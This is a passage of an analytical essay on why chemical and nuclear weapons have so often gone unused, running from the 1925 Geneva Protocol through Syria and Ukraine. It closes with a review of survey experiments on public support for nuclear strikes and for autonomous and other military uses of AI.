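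Price argues that the norm survived because diplomats could present each new ban as a repetition of an old one. After the war, the chemical industry wanted protective tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to stay in existence, so both exaggerated what gas would do to cities. Opponents of gas spread the same frightening stories. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like other weapons and forbid its use only against cities and civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a complete ban instead. Price and Tannenwald explain in *Norms and Deterrence* that the other delegates accepted it because it seemed to add little to the Hague declaration and the Versailles treaty, and because they could still prepare for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but diplomats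 reused its clause in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of poison gas in war. Most states joined with the reservation that the protocol would not bind them towards a state that broke it, so in effect they promised only not to use gas first.

Price doubts that governments banned gas because it is horrible, since many of the people who had faced it did not think it was worse than shellfire. The strategist B. H. Liddell Hart was gassed in the war and later recommended gas as more humane than conventional weapons. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". Senator David Reed complained that under the Geneva Protocol American soldiers would have to blow up or bayonet "the next savage race" they fought instead of "blinding them for an hour or so". Gas was unusual because people objected to it even when armies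 used it only on soldiers, whereas they objected to bombs and shells mainly when these hit civilians. Few civilians had been exposed to gas in the war, so they never got used to it as they later did to bombing.

This is good evidence that cruelty alone did not produce the stigma, though the lobbyists' campaign would have failed if people had not found gas frightening. Price and Tannenwald are less convincing when they dismiss low utility as an explanation. They point out that soldiers never all agreed that gas was useless, but soldiers seldom all agree about any weapon. They also acknowledge that gas was the easiest of the new offensive weapons to defend against. The delegates' indifference in 1899 fits the old saying that states ban only weapons they don't need, but the saying fits 1925 less well because by then everyone had seen gas work.

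### Europe, 1939–45

Many people expected gas to be used heavily in the next European war, and by 1939 the British government had handed out millions of gas masks. But neither side used gas on the battlefield in Europe during the Second World War, even when it was losing.

The usual explanation is fear of retaliation. 1914-1918-online's *Military Lessons of the First World War* says that leaders knew how potent gas was and feared that the enemy would reply in kind, perhaps against civilians or prisoners. Price agrees that this fear largely restrained Hitler. Moral revulsion can hardly have restrained him, since his government was murdering people with gas in its camps.

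Price and Tannenwald ask why leaders feared gas attacks more than firebombing, which both sides carried out despite the certainty of reprisals. They answer that diplomats had already turned gas into a symbolic threshold. Another explanation follows from the decision rule. Air forces believed that bombing cities might win the war, so they accepted heavy reprisals for it. Gas promised much less against troops with masks, too little to justify the same reprisals. Modest military utility and a strong fear of retaliation can together produce restraint that neither would produce alone.

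Gas also had practical drawbacks. A change of wind could blow it back, masks slowed the attackers as well as the defenders, and mustard gas stayed on ground an advancing army had to cross. These drawbacks mattered most to Germany while it was winning. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that Germany had few of its latest agents in deliverable form when the war began. Early victories with ordinary weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials gave it further reasons to neglect gas.

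By June 1944 gas had become more useful militarily, because the Allies had to land on a few crowded beaches. Price thinks it could have been decisive there. The low-utility explanation predicts that Germany would have used it, but Germany did not, most likely because Allied bombers could have gassed its cities. Price also mentions a claim that Hitler ordered the use of gas near the end of the war and that his generals refused because they thought it madness. If the claim is true, their reason sounds more like fear of the consequences than moral disgust.

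The political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes much of the restraint to the armed forces themselves. In 1939 the main powers hoped to avoid gas, the bombing of cities and submarine attacks on merchant ships, but only the limit on gas lasted. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* argues that this was because each service prepared for the kind of fighting it believed in. Bombing suited the air forces' idea of how to win a war, but the German army prized fast offensives and associated gas with the stalemate of the trenches. Armies that disliked gas bought little of it and trained little with it, so their leaders had no attractive gas option when they asked for one.

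Price does not dispute that armies were unprepared, but asks why. A postwar German account partly blamed legal restrictions for the low priority given to gas, which suggests the stigma had made gas less useful in advance. The generals might also have disliked gas simply because it had failed to break the deadlock in 1915–18.

Unpreparedness explains why gas went unused better for the early years than for the later ones, and better for Germany than for Britain. Schmidt argues in *Preparing for Poison Warfare* that scholars have not fully recognised how close the Allies came to using gas. In June 1940, with a German invasion expected, the head of the British army, Sir John Dill, proposed using it on troops as they landed. Major General Henderson, a senior member of his staff, objected that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. The stigma explanation predicts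 private moral objections like this one, but Britain prepared to spray the beaches anyway. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by the historian Marion Girard Dorsey, concludes that Britain and the United States hesitated partly because of world opinion, and that law was more a stated motive than a real one.

### Marshall's proposal

American forces in the Pacific had better reasons to use gas than any army in Europe. Japanese soldiers fought from caves and tunnels, and nearly 7,000 Americans died taking the small island of Iwo Jima. Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the Chemical Warfare Service called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses". Price and Tannenwald say the United States had no retaliation to fear. If they are right, its decision not to use gas would be the strongest evidence in the chemical record against the low-utility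 and deterrence explanations.

They overstate the case somewhat. Until Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, American gas attacks in the Pacific might have led to German gas attacks in Europe. Only the last three months of the war provide a test without that risk, and General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, proposed using gas exactly three weeks after the surrender.

Marshall raised the idea of using gas on 29 May with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and Stimson's assistant John McCloy, who wrote a memorandum of the conversation. Marshall suggested drenching an area, possibly with mustard gas, and standing off until the defenders were too sick to fight. He had already asked his staff where the stocks were and how quickly they could reach the front. The targets would be the last pockets of resistance, not civilians. These pockets had no military significance except that someone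 had to clear them. He considered gas no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers. He expected public opinion to be a difficulty but thought the government could deal with it.

President Franklin Roosevelt, who hated gas and had publicly promised in 1943 not to use it first, died in April 1945. Price notes that his successor, Harry Truman, did not seem to share the feeling, and that wartime propaganda had made many Americans more willing to gas the Japanese. Planners kept studying gas for the invasion of Japan, but Japan surrendered in August. Price suspects that another year or two of fighting on the islands might have ended American restraint.

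Research on *sacred values* offers one way to reconcile such a proposal with a real taboo. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term for values that people refuse to trade for money or convenience. People are outraged by an offer to sell a child, but they see a choice between saving one child and saving another as a tragedy in which either decision may be excusable. By analogy, a leader might refuse to use gas to save money or time, however much it saved, but use it to save his own soldiers. The decision would then depend on what kind of gain the weapon offers, as well as on how large G is.

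Marshall's choice of targets fits this argument unusually well. By his own account, those pockets had no other military significance, so the main benefit of using gas would have been saving American lives. But any ordinary cost-benefit calculation would also count those lives. His reasoning doesn't resemble a tragic choice either, because he never described gas as a terrible necessity. He compared it with flamethrowers, which he was already using, and so denied that it belonged in a special category. The sacred-value argument would have better support if there were a record of Marshall rejecting gas earlier, when its only benefit would have been speed.

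The same government dropped two atomic bombs ten weeks later. Marshall had also briefly looked into using atomic bombs on the battlefield during an invasion of Japan. Using gas in caves would have killed far fewer civilians than the bombs did, but gas already had a stigma in 1945 and the atomic bomb did not. The atomic bomb also had a chance of ending the war, while gas would only have made the islands easier to capture.

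### Enemies who could not reply

Outside Europe, governments showed less restraint. Spain used mustard gas against rebels in Morocco in the 1920s, Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China. Egypt bombed villages in Yemen with phosgene and mustard gas in the 1960s. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, and Syria used them against its own towns starting in 2013 or earlier.

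The most useful comparisons are within a single country. Italy used gas against Ethiopians but not against British troops a few years later, and Japan used it against Chinese soldiers but not against Americans. Each government had the same weapons and had heard the same condemnations in both cases, but it faced a different enemy.

Deterrence explains the difference most easily, because the victims had little or no gas to retaliate with. The low-utility explanation also fits well, since gas is far more effective against people without masks or training. A strict taboo fits poorly, because it would have protected helpless enemies too.

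Price and Tannenwald defend the stigma explanation by arguing that the norm applied mainly among "civilized" nations. The Hague declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another, and Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they could take a different view because they lived on "a civilized continent". But the people Europeans called uncivilised usually had no gas or masks, so the stigma explanation with this exception predicts almost the same victims as deterrence does. Egypt's use of gas in Yemen is easier to explain by the victims' weakness, because Egyptians had no obvious reason to regard other Arabs as uncivilised.

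Price and Tannenwald list the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan among the wars in which one side refrained from using chemical weapons despite having no chemical retaliation to fear. These cases support stigma or prudence as explanations, although in several of them the weaker side had a powerful patron. Vietnam belongs on the list only if tear gas and defoliants are not counted as chemical weapons. American forces used both there and insisted that neither was a chemical weapon.

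*Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021) examines how other governments reacted to chemical attacks. European powers knew about Spain's use of mustard gas and kept quiet, and no Japanese official stood trial in Tokyo for chemical warfare in China. During the Iran–Iraq war, the UN Security Council asked both sides to observe the Geneva Protocol, although there was no conclusive evidence that Iran was using gas systematically. When Russian agents used a nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Western governments quickly expelled dozens of Russian diplomats. Horschig and Tezcür compare this with the silence after Amnesty International reported chemical attacks in Darfur in 2016. The evidence from Darfur was weaker, as they partly admit, so the identity of the victims may not explain the whole difference.

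If they are right, D, the damage from disgrace, depends on whom a government gasses, and users could expect little punishment for attacking people whom powerful states cared little about. Yet many still hid their attacks. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war, then said it supported the general prohibition but had a right to defend its homeland. Price and Tannenwald contrast this with Germany's open defence of gas in 1915. The change suggests the norm had grown stronger, even if it didn't protect the Kurds.

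### Iraq in 1991 and Syria

In the 1991 Gulf War, three years after its war with Iran ended, Iraq faced a coalition that was much better protected against chemical weapons than Iran had been and had more ways to retaliate. One American intelligence officer expected the war to be "chemical probably from the very first hour", but Iraq fired no chemical weapons at the coalition.

Moral scruples cannot explain why Iraq did not use chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, because its government had recently gassed its own citizens. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that they had taken Washington's empty hints of nuclear retaliation seriously. They had a motive to say so, because it made their restraint look prudent rather than weak. Coalition soldiers also had protective suits, and bombing had badly disrupted the Iraqi army. Either fear of retaliation or the low value of gas against prepared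 troops would have been enough to explain Iraq's restraint.

Syria shows both the strength and the limits of the stigma. In August 2013 a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta brought the United States close to air strikes, which more than 100,000 deaths by other means had not done. President Barack Obama said that the world, not he, had set the "red line". Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans possession as well as use, and handed over its declared stockpile of weapons, even though its government still had a use for them.

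The attacks continued. Investigators for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The United States, Britain and France had already responded with missile strikes, as the United States alone had done after a sarin attack the year before. The Syrian government evidently thought gas was worth using despite such strikes, because it could drive people out of rebel towns, where few had masks and nobody could retaliate in kind.

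### Chemical agents in Ukraine

In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian soldiers. It thought the aim was to drive them out of fortified positions. That November the OPCW confirmed that a grenade and soil from a trench near the front contained the tear gas CS, but did not say who had used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian use of chemical weapons had become widespread. The Dutch defence minister cited Ukrainian figures of about 9,000 incidents and at least three deaths. Russia denies using them.

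The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. The count of three deaths in thousands of incidents leaves out soldiers who were driven from a dugout by the gas and then killed by ordinary weapons. A small amount of irritant gas has some military utility for forcing soldiers into the open, and Russia can use it without contaminating ground that its own troops need to cross.

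Ukraine has no chemical arsenal, so it cannot deter Russia by threatening to respond in kind. Russia's denials suggest that it still expects some disgrace, which may also explain why the reports describe irritants and an old choking agent on the battlefield but no nerve agents. But milder agents are also easier to handle near one's own soldiers, so the choice of agent is weak evidence of stigma. Disgrace probably did Russia little further harm in any case, because Western governments had already imposed heavy sanctions on it for the invasion itself.

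### Nuclear weapons as a substitute

People often call chemical weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb". Horowitz and Narang (2014) tested the idea in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, using data on which states had sought or possessed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They found that states tended to pursue the three types together, but lost interest in chemical and biological weapons after acquiring nuclear ones.

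This supports the low-utility explanation in the relative sense of G. A chemical arsenal that deters invasion is valuable to a state with nothing stronger, but much less valuable once that state has nuclear weapons. The substitution applies to deterrence and prestige more than to fighting, since a nuclear warhead cannot replace a tear-gas grenade in a trench. The United States and the Soviet Union are large exceptions, as both kept building chemical weapons for decades after they had the atomic bomb. The underlying data are also open to question. *Do states treat chemical and biological weapons* (2021), a chapter in a book that calls the poor man's atomic bomb a myth, retests the idea with a new dataset.

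If the pattern is real, nuclear powers' condemnation of chemical weapons is less impressive, because they were giving up a weapon they had a substitute for. Several Arab governments made a similar complaint and refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel kept its undeclared nuclear arsenal, though they did not claim that using gas was acceptable. Syria was one of them until 2013.

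## Survey experiments on nuclear strikes and autonomous weapons

In most of the historical cases, a government that held back had several reasons for doing so, and nobody can rerun the Korean War with a better bomb or a weaker enemy to see which ones mattered. In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of an invented scenario and randomly assign each participant to read one, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come from whatever the researchers changed. The participants are usually ordinary citizens, so their answers are direct evidence about public attitudes. They are evidence about how governments would act only if leaders share those attitudes or have to respect them.

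### Separating utility from aversion

The basic design keeps the target fixed and varies the weapon and its chance of success. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people read about an enemy laboratory. Half of them learn that a nuclear strike and a conventional strike each have an 80% chance of destroying it, so the nuclear weapon has no extra military utility. The other half learn that the conventional strike has only a 40% chance. If 15% of the first group and 45% of the second choose the nuclear strike, the 30-point difference is the effect of utility. The other 55% of the second group are averse enough to nuclear weapons to refuse the strike even though it would double the chance of success. If the public held a nuclear taboo, hardly anyone in either group would choose the nuclear strike.

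This comparison separates G, the military gain, from concerns about retaliation, precedent and disgrace, but not those concerns from one another. Researchers can remove most of the fear of retaliation by choosing an enemy without nuclear weapons. To distinguish moral objections from fear of precedent, they mostly have to ask participants for their reasons. The answers are weaker evidence because people do not always know or admit why they made a choice.

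### Evidence against a public taboo

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) used a survey experiment to test whether Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable. Participants read about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on an atomic bomb, and about nuclear and conventional strikes that might destroy it. Support for the nuclear strike rose steeply as its advantage grew, reaching 55.7% in the second version of the scenario and 77.2% in the third, according to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. In another version, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians, compared with 100 for the conventional strike. In that version, 39% preferred the nuclear strike, and 52% said they would approve of it if they learned of it afterwards.

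Press and colleagues concluded that the American public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and decides mainly by military utility. Those who opposed a strike seemed to do so mostly because they feared that other states would later use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. As explanations of non-use among the public, the study gives the most support to low utility, less to T. V. Paul's prudent tradition, and little to Nina Tannenwald's taboo.

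By contrast, ordinary polls had suggested that American support for the atomic bombings of Japan had fallen. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, describes a 1945 poll in which 53.5% of Americans supported dropping both bombs and another 22.7% wished the United States had quickly dropped many more. In 2015, 28.5% supported dropping both, 2.9% wanted more, and 31.6% would have preferred a demonstration over an unpopulated area. But a question about 1945 lets people condemn the bombing without saying what they would have done instead.

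Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino wrote a modern version of Truman's choice for an experiment they ran in 2015 and published in 2017. In their scenario, the United States punishes Iran with sanctions for violating a nuclear agreement, Iran attacks, and a difficult ground war follows. The president can fight on and lose another 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 60% of participants supported a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, according to Sagan's account in The Harvard Crimson (2017). A majority also supported a strike that would kill two million. Because the bomb in this scenario is aimed at civilians, the result is evidence against the strength of both the norm against using nuclear weapons and the norm against deliberately killing non-combatants.

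Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery replied in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) that such scenarios were "fairly unrealistic". They objected that participants had to choose between a nuclear strike and a ground war with heavy casualties, when a real president would have other options. They also found that support for a nuclear strike fell when the survey prompted people to think about ethical norms. They argue that much of the public's aversion to nuclear weapons comes from the norm that protects civilians.

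Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, defends the hard scenarios. He argues that a norm is easy to uphold when breaking it would gain nothing, so the test has to offer a gain. He compares the American norm against torture, which looked firm until the attacks of September 2001 seemed to give torture a purpose. He is right that the scenario needs a benefit, but this does not answer the complaint about missing options. There is also no neutral amount of moral prompting. In a real crisis, lawyers and allied governments would raise the objections that a short news article leaves out, while other people would call for revenge. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, also objected to fictitious scenarios without real political stakes, and instead used Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. Sagan and Valentino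 have since moved in a similar direction. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that they found attitudes shifting with the arguments people read in the press.

### How many soldiers a bomb has to save

The Iran scenario put 20,000 American lives at stake. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, published in the Texas National Security Review in June 2026, varied that number. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers surveyed 2,957 Americans, with roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Some read that continuing the ground war would cost 100 American lives, and others read 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000. One group saw no figure for deaths and read only about political tension and public opposition to the war. In most versions, using the bomb would prevent any further American deaths, and the United States would win the war with or without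 it.

When American deaths were not mentioned, 13.8% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, compared with 50% when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. For a strike that would kill two million, support rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. Utility therefore matters a great deal even when victory is already certain and the only gain is soldiers' lives. Still, about 70% of all choices were for continuing the ground war, so these respondents were more restrained than those behind Sagan's 60% figure. Part of the difference may come from the question, because people approve of strikes they would not have chosen themselves.

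The study also shows that people do not weigh lives consistently. Saving 8,000 soldiers drew more support when it cut expected deaths from 8,000 to zero than from 20,000 to 12,000. The researchers explain this with *prospect theory*, a psychological theory in which each additional life seems to matter less as the total grows.

Later in the survey, every participant chose again, this time among the ground war, the bomb that would kill 100,000 people and the bomb that would kill two million. Among those who had first seen only the larger bomb, support for either nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. The addition of the smaller bomb may explain this rise, since a person can sensibly reject two million deaths and accept 100,000. But among those who had first seen only the smaller bomb, just 32.2% chose a nuclear strike from the same three options. The difference of almost eight points comes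 from what people had seen first, and neither a fixed taboo nor a steady calculation of utility would produce it.

Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to support the smaller strike (43.5% against 20.6%). The researchers attribute most of the gap to punitive attitudes, because it shrinks or disappears among people with similar scores on a scale of punitiveness. But their scale includes opinions on abortion, gun ownership, border closure and Confederate monuments. Republicans and Democrats disagree on these issues anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from a wish to punish.

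### When another country launches the weapon

The harm a country suffers from setting a precedent and being disgraced depends partly on how foreigners react. American leaders in the Cold War expected a terrible reaction. NSC 68, an influential 1950 government paper, predicted that the American people would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that a larger share of people in other countries, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just.

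In *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, Schwartz (2024) summarises four experiments that test this expectation by changing the country that launches the bomb. In one, about 800 Americans read that a nuclear strike had destroyed an underground Islamic State laboratory for atomic weapons and unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians. The attacker was the United States, France, Russia or Pakistan, depending on the version. A second experiment made either the United States or Israel the attacker in the Iran scenario. A third asked Indians about a strike by India, the United States or Pakistan, and a fourth compared nuclear with conventional strikes by the United States and Russia.

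Participants did not judge a nuclear strike by an ally or partner statistically significantly more harshly than one by their own government. They judged nuclear strikes by other countries more harshly, but they did the same for conventional attacks, so their objection was more to the attacker than to the weapon. Overall support for a nuclear strike ranged from 37% to 54%.

If allied publics do react this way, Truman and Dulles overestimated how much a nuclear strike would have hurt them, and the material part of D is smaller than the tradition explanation assumes. But this evidence is limited, partly because Schwartz had predicted that people would be less supportive of a strike by an ally and explained the result only after seeing it. With only about 200 people reading each version, the experiment could also have missed a difference of several points. Americans judging a French strike on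 terrorists are in a different position from West Europeans in 1950, who had reason to fear that the war would spread to their own cities. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. Schwartz also grants that many people rejected nuclear use despite the benefits described, which he takes as evidence of a real norm that is weaker than a taboo.

### A ranking of six weapons

Most of these studies compare nuclear weapons only with conventional ones. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, compared nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional and cyber weapons. In January 2023 they surveyed 1,046 American adults through an online panel matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity.

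In their scenario, Japan, an American ally, is in conflict with China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and the United States considers striking a factory that makes weapons for enemy warships. The researchers used a *conjoint* design, which randomly varies several features of each option simultaneously. The features were the country attacked (China or Russia), the type of weapon, the chance of success (95% or 65%) and the death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people). Each participant saw ten pairs of strikes. For each pair, they rated their approval of both strikes on a five-point scale and then chose one. The experiment produced about 20,000 ratings.

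The features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate each one's effect on approval separately. The baseline, a conventional strike on Russia with a 65% chance of success and "some" deaths, scored 2.84.

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon | −0.76 |
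| Nuclear weapon | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths | −0.57 |

Switching to a nuclear weapon lowered approval about five times as much as increasing the chance of success from 65% to 95% raised it. Estimated approval is 2.11 (2.84 − 0.91 + 0.18) for a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and "some" deaths, and 2.27 (2.84 − 0.57) for a conventional strike with a 65% chance and "a massive amount" of deaths. On these estimates, people prefer the conventional strike even though it is less likely to work and kills far more people.

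In forced choices between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a 65% chance, participants also favored the non-nuclear strike, choosing it 76% of the time. The non-nuclear strike could be chemical or biological, which participants disliked too, so the figure would probably be higher if the alternative were always conventional.

Even so, this is not a strict taboo. Average approval of a nuclear strike was low, near "somewhat disapprove", but it rose by about 0.15 points when the strike was more likely to succeed, compared with 0.27 for a conventional strike. The pattern is closer to a stigma that counts heavily against use but can be outweighed, meaning that D is large but finite.

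The study also found that Americans disliked chemical weapons slightly less than nuclear ones. More than two-thirds strongly supported a ban on each kind of weapon of mass destruction. Participants viewed cluster munitions much more like conventional weapons, and less than a third strongly supported banning them. Smetana and colleagues (2023) had found more aversion to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, perhaps because people associate gas with "rogue" states. Blair and colleagues (2022) found that many people who profess the chemical taboo do not sincerely believe in it.

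### Why 2013 and 2023 gave different answers

A better chance of success persuaded many Americans to favor a nuclear strike in 2013, but it seldom did in the 2023 survey. Allison and colleagues offer several reasons. Their participants could compare nuclear weapons with five alternatives instead of one. The chances of success also varied in both directions, so the nuclear strike was not always the more effective option. This variation may have affected how people approached the whole survey, but it cannot directly explain the 76%, which comes only from pairs in which the nuclear strike was more likely to work.

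The difference in enemy is a more convincing explanation, because China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons and Al-Qaeda could not. Allison and colleagues doubt that fear of retaliation explains the ranking of weapons, because participants expected a significant counterattack whatever weapon the United States used. The share expecting one was 87.1% after a conventional strike and 87.6% after a chemical strike. Participants thought cluster munitions were the most likely to provoke a response, yet they were fairly tolerant of them.

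These answers cover only the likelihood of a counterattack, but R also depends on its severity, which the survey did not ask about. If a person puts the chance of a counterattack at 87% in both cases but expects missiles in reply to a conventional strike and the loss of Los Angeles in reply to a nuclear one, R is much larger for the nuclear strike. Some of the nuclear penalty in the table may therefore reflect deterrence. Deterrence explains the chemical and biological penalties less easily, though a participant might fear a nuclear reply to those strikes as well.

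The gain was also smaller, because the target was a factory supplying warships in someone else's conflict rather than a terrorist atomic bomb that directly threatened American cities. The nuclear strike's 95% chance of success was only about one and a half times the 65% chance of the alternative, whereas in the 2013 version with heavy civilian casualties it was twice as likely to work. The two results are therefore compatible. Many Americans would accept a nuclear strike that promised a large gain against an enemy who could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but would reject one that promised a modest gain against an enemy who could. Measuring how much of the difference is due to the enemy would require running the six-weapon comparison against a country without nuclear weapons.

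### What people think of autonomous weapons

Most poll respondents oppose autonomous weapons when asked about them directly. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reported a 2018 poll in which 61% opposed them and 22% supported them. India was the main exception, with 50% in support, and Israelis were evenly divided, with 41% on each side. Opposition was 60% in China and 52% in the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reported a second Ipsos poll, from December 2020, in which 62% were opposed and 21% in support across 28 countries. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, paid for that poll.

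Such polls leave out what anyone would gain by using autonomous weapons. Polls about Hiroshima had the same gap, which made Americans look more averse to nuclear weapons than they later turned out to be. In experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave Americans more context. They became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. Mentioning rivals also shifted opinion in an older survey of American internet users by Brookings, a research institute in Washington. At first, 30% thought the United States should develop AI for warfare and 39% thought it should not. When the question added that adversaries were already developing it, 45% were in favour and 25% against. Gallup found in 2025 that opinion still shifts when rivals build such weapons.

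*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) examined three possible reasons for Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons: fear of accidents, worry that nobody would be responsible for them, and the belief that it is undignified for a machine to kill a person. Participants' attitudes depended heavily on whether they thought autonomous weapons made more errors than human-controlled ones. The paper found limited evidence that concern for human dignity made people oppose the weapons.

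Nearly all such experiments used American participants, and many involved terrorist targets, which might make any weapon popular. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over Metal*, therefore ran one in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what participants read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks affected people in much the same way in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese participants were more supportive overall. The lack of a significant difference between enemies suggests that the earlier American results did not depend on terrorists as targets.

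### Other military uses of AI

A weapon that chooses its own targets is only one military use of AI. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States for Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. Every participant rated how appropriate six uses were:

- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
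- recommending safe evacuation routes during combat
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying possible targets for future air strikes
- suggesting ways to attack during combat
- automatically detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention

Support was lower for lethal than for non-lethal uses, and it fell as the machine took over more of the decision. The last use was the least popular in all nine countries. People otherwise made few distinctions among the uses.

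The best predictor of support across the six uses was the belief that AI benefits society, for instance by helping the economy or helping governments manage crises, followed by a favourable attitude to military force. Participants also said whether they agreed with three statements of principled opposition, such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Their answers mattered mostly for the fully autonomous weapon, and had little to do with support for military AI in general. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive, possibly because they thought their country must not fall behind. Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to be less supportive.

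These findings are correlations, because researchers cannot randomly assign a belief in the benefits of AI. The six uses also differ in more than the researchers' two dimensions. The AI system itself kills people only in the last use. In the other two lethal uses it identifies targets or makes suggestions, and people may assume that an officer checks its output. The survey therefore cannot fully separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of a machine that kills. Including a weapon that fires only after a person approves each shot would have helped to separate them.

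### Is the aversion to autonomy fixed?

In the experiments, aversion to autonomous weapons, like aversion to nuclear weapons, weakens if the weapon works better or saves the lives of one's own soldiers. A strict taboo would hold in both cases. Some people do object on principle, and in the nine-country survey they oppose fully autonomous killing, as a taboo explanation would predict. But if most of the public objected on principle, information about accuracy would have had little effect.

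The rest of the opposition may also have a moral basis. A weapon that picks the wrong target is militarily wasteful, but it also kills people who should not have died, and an experiment on error rates cannot separate these two concerns. Either way, opposition based on errors should decline if autonomous weapons become more accurate than soldiers, just as the objection that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate is weaker when applied to small, precise ones.

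Publics tend to support a nuclear strike less if the enemy also has nuclear weapons, because the enemy could strike back, but they support developing autonomous weapons more if rivals are developing them. This fits the decision rule. A country that joins an arms race already under way sets little precedent, so P is small, and G is larger because its soldiers would otherwise face autonomous weapons without having any of their own. The two findings are not fully comparable, however, because one concerns using a weapon and the other mostly concerns building it. A person could want autonomous weapons as a deterrent and still oppose using them first.

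The experiments also do not show which aversion is stronger. In the six-weapon study, the word "nuclear" lowered approval even when the death toll and the chance of success stayed the same. The study did not include autonomous weapons, which Allison and colleagues leave for future research. Adding them as a seventh type, with the same odds and casualties, would show whether autonomy lowers approval as much as gas does, as little as cluster munitions do, or not at all, as with cyber weapons.

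### From publics to leaders

Several experiments suggest that politicians and officers pay attention to the public. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) found that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use military force when citizens supported it, and that they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that polling data changed British parliamentarians' views on international questions. Lin-Greenberg (2021) showed that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. Most directly, Smetana and colleagues (2025) found that public preferences can affect policymakers' willingness to support using nuclear weapons.

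Leaders also influence public opinion. Post and Sechser (2022) found that statements by political elites against nuclear use reduce public support for it. When President Joe Biden, a Democrat, sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, more Democrats supported the decision than opposed it, while most Republicans opposed it. Republicans are the more hawkish party in every American study of the Iran scenario, so their opposition probably reflected who had made the decision rather than a special distaste for cruel weapons. If people take their opinions from leaders, a poll taken before a crisis is a poor guide to what the public would tolerate during one.

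A leader who acts first may face even less resistance. In the 2013 study, support for the nuclear strike that killed 25,000 civilians was 13 points higher when people judged it afterwards than when they chose in advance. Public opinion would only weakly restrain a president who expected this reaction.

The historical record also suggests that American leaders did not simply obey public opinion. Truman stopped the atomic bombing of Japan when most Americans approved of it. Senior officials in Cold War wargames declined to launch nuclear weapons, though their opponent had nuclear weapons, which gave them more to fear than the participants in the al-Qaeda scenario. Leaders may be more restrained than the public because they are better informed about the consequences or have to answer for them. If so, majority support for a hypothetical strike would be good evidence against a taboo among citizens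 but weak evidence about leaders.

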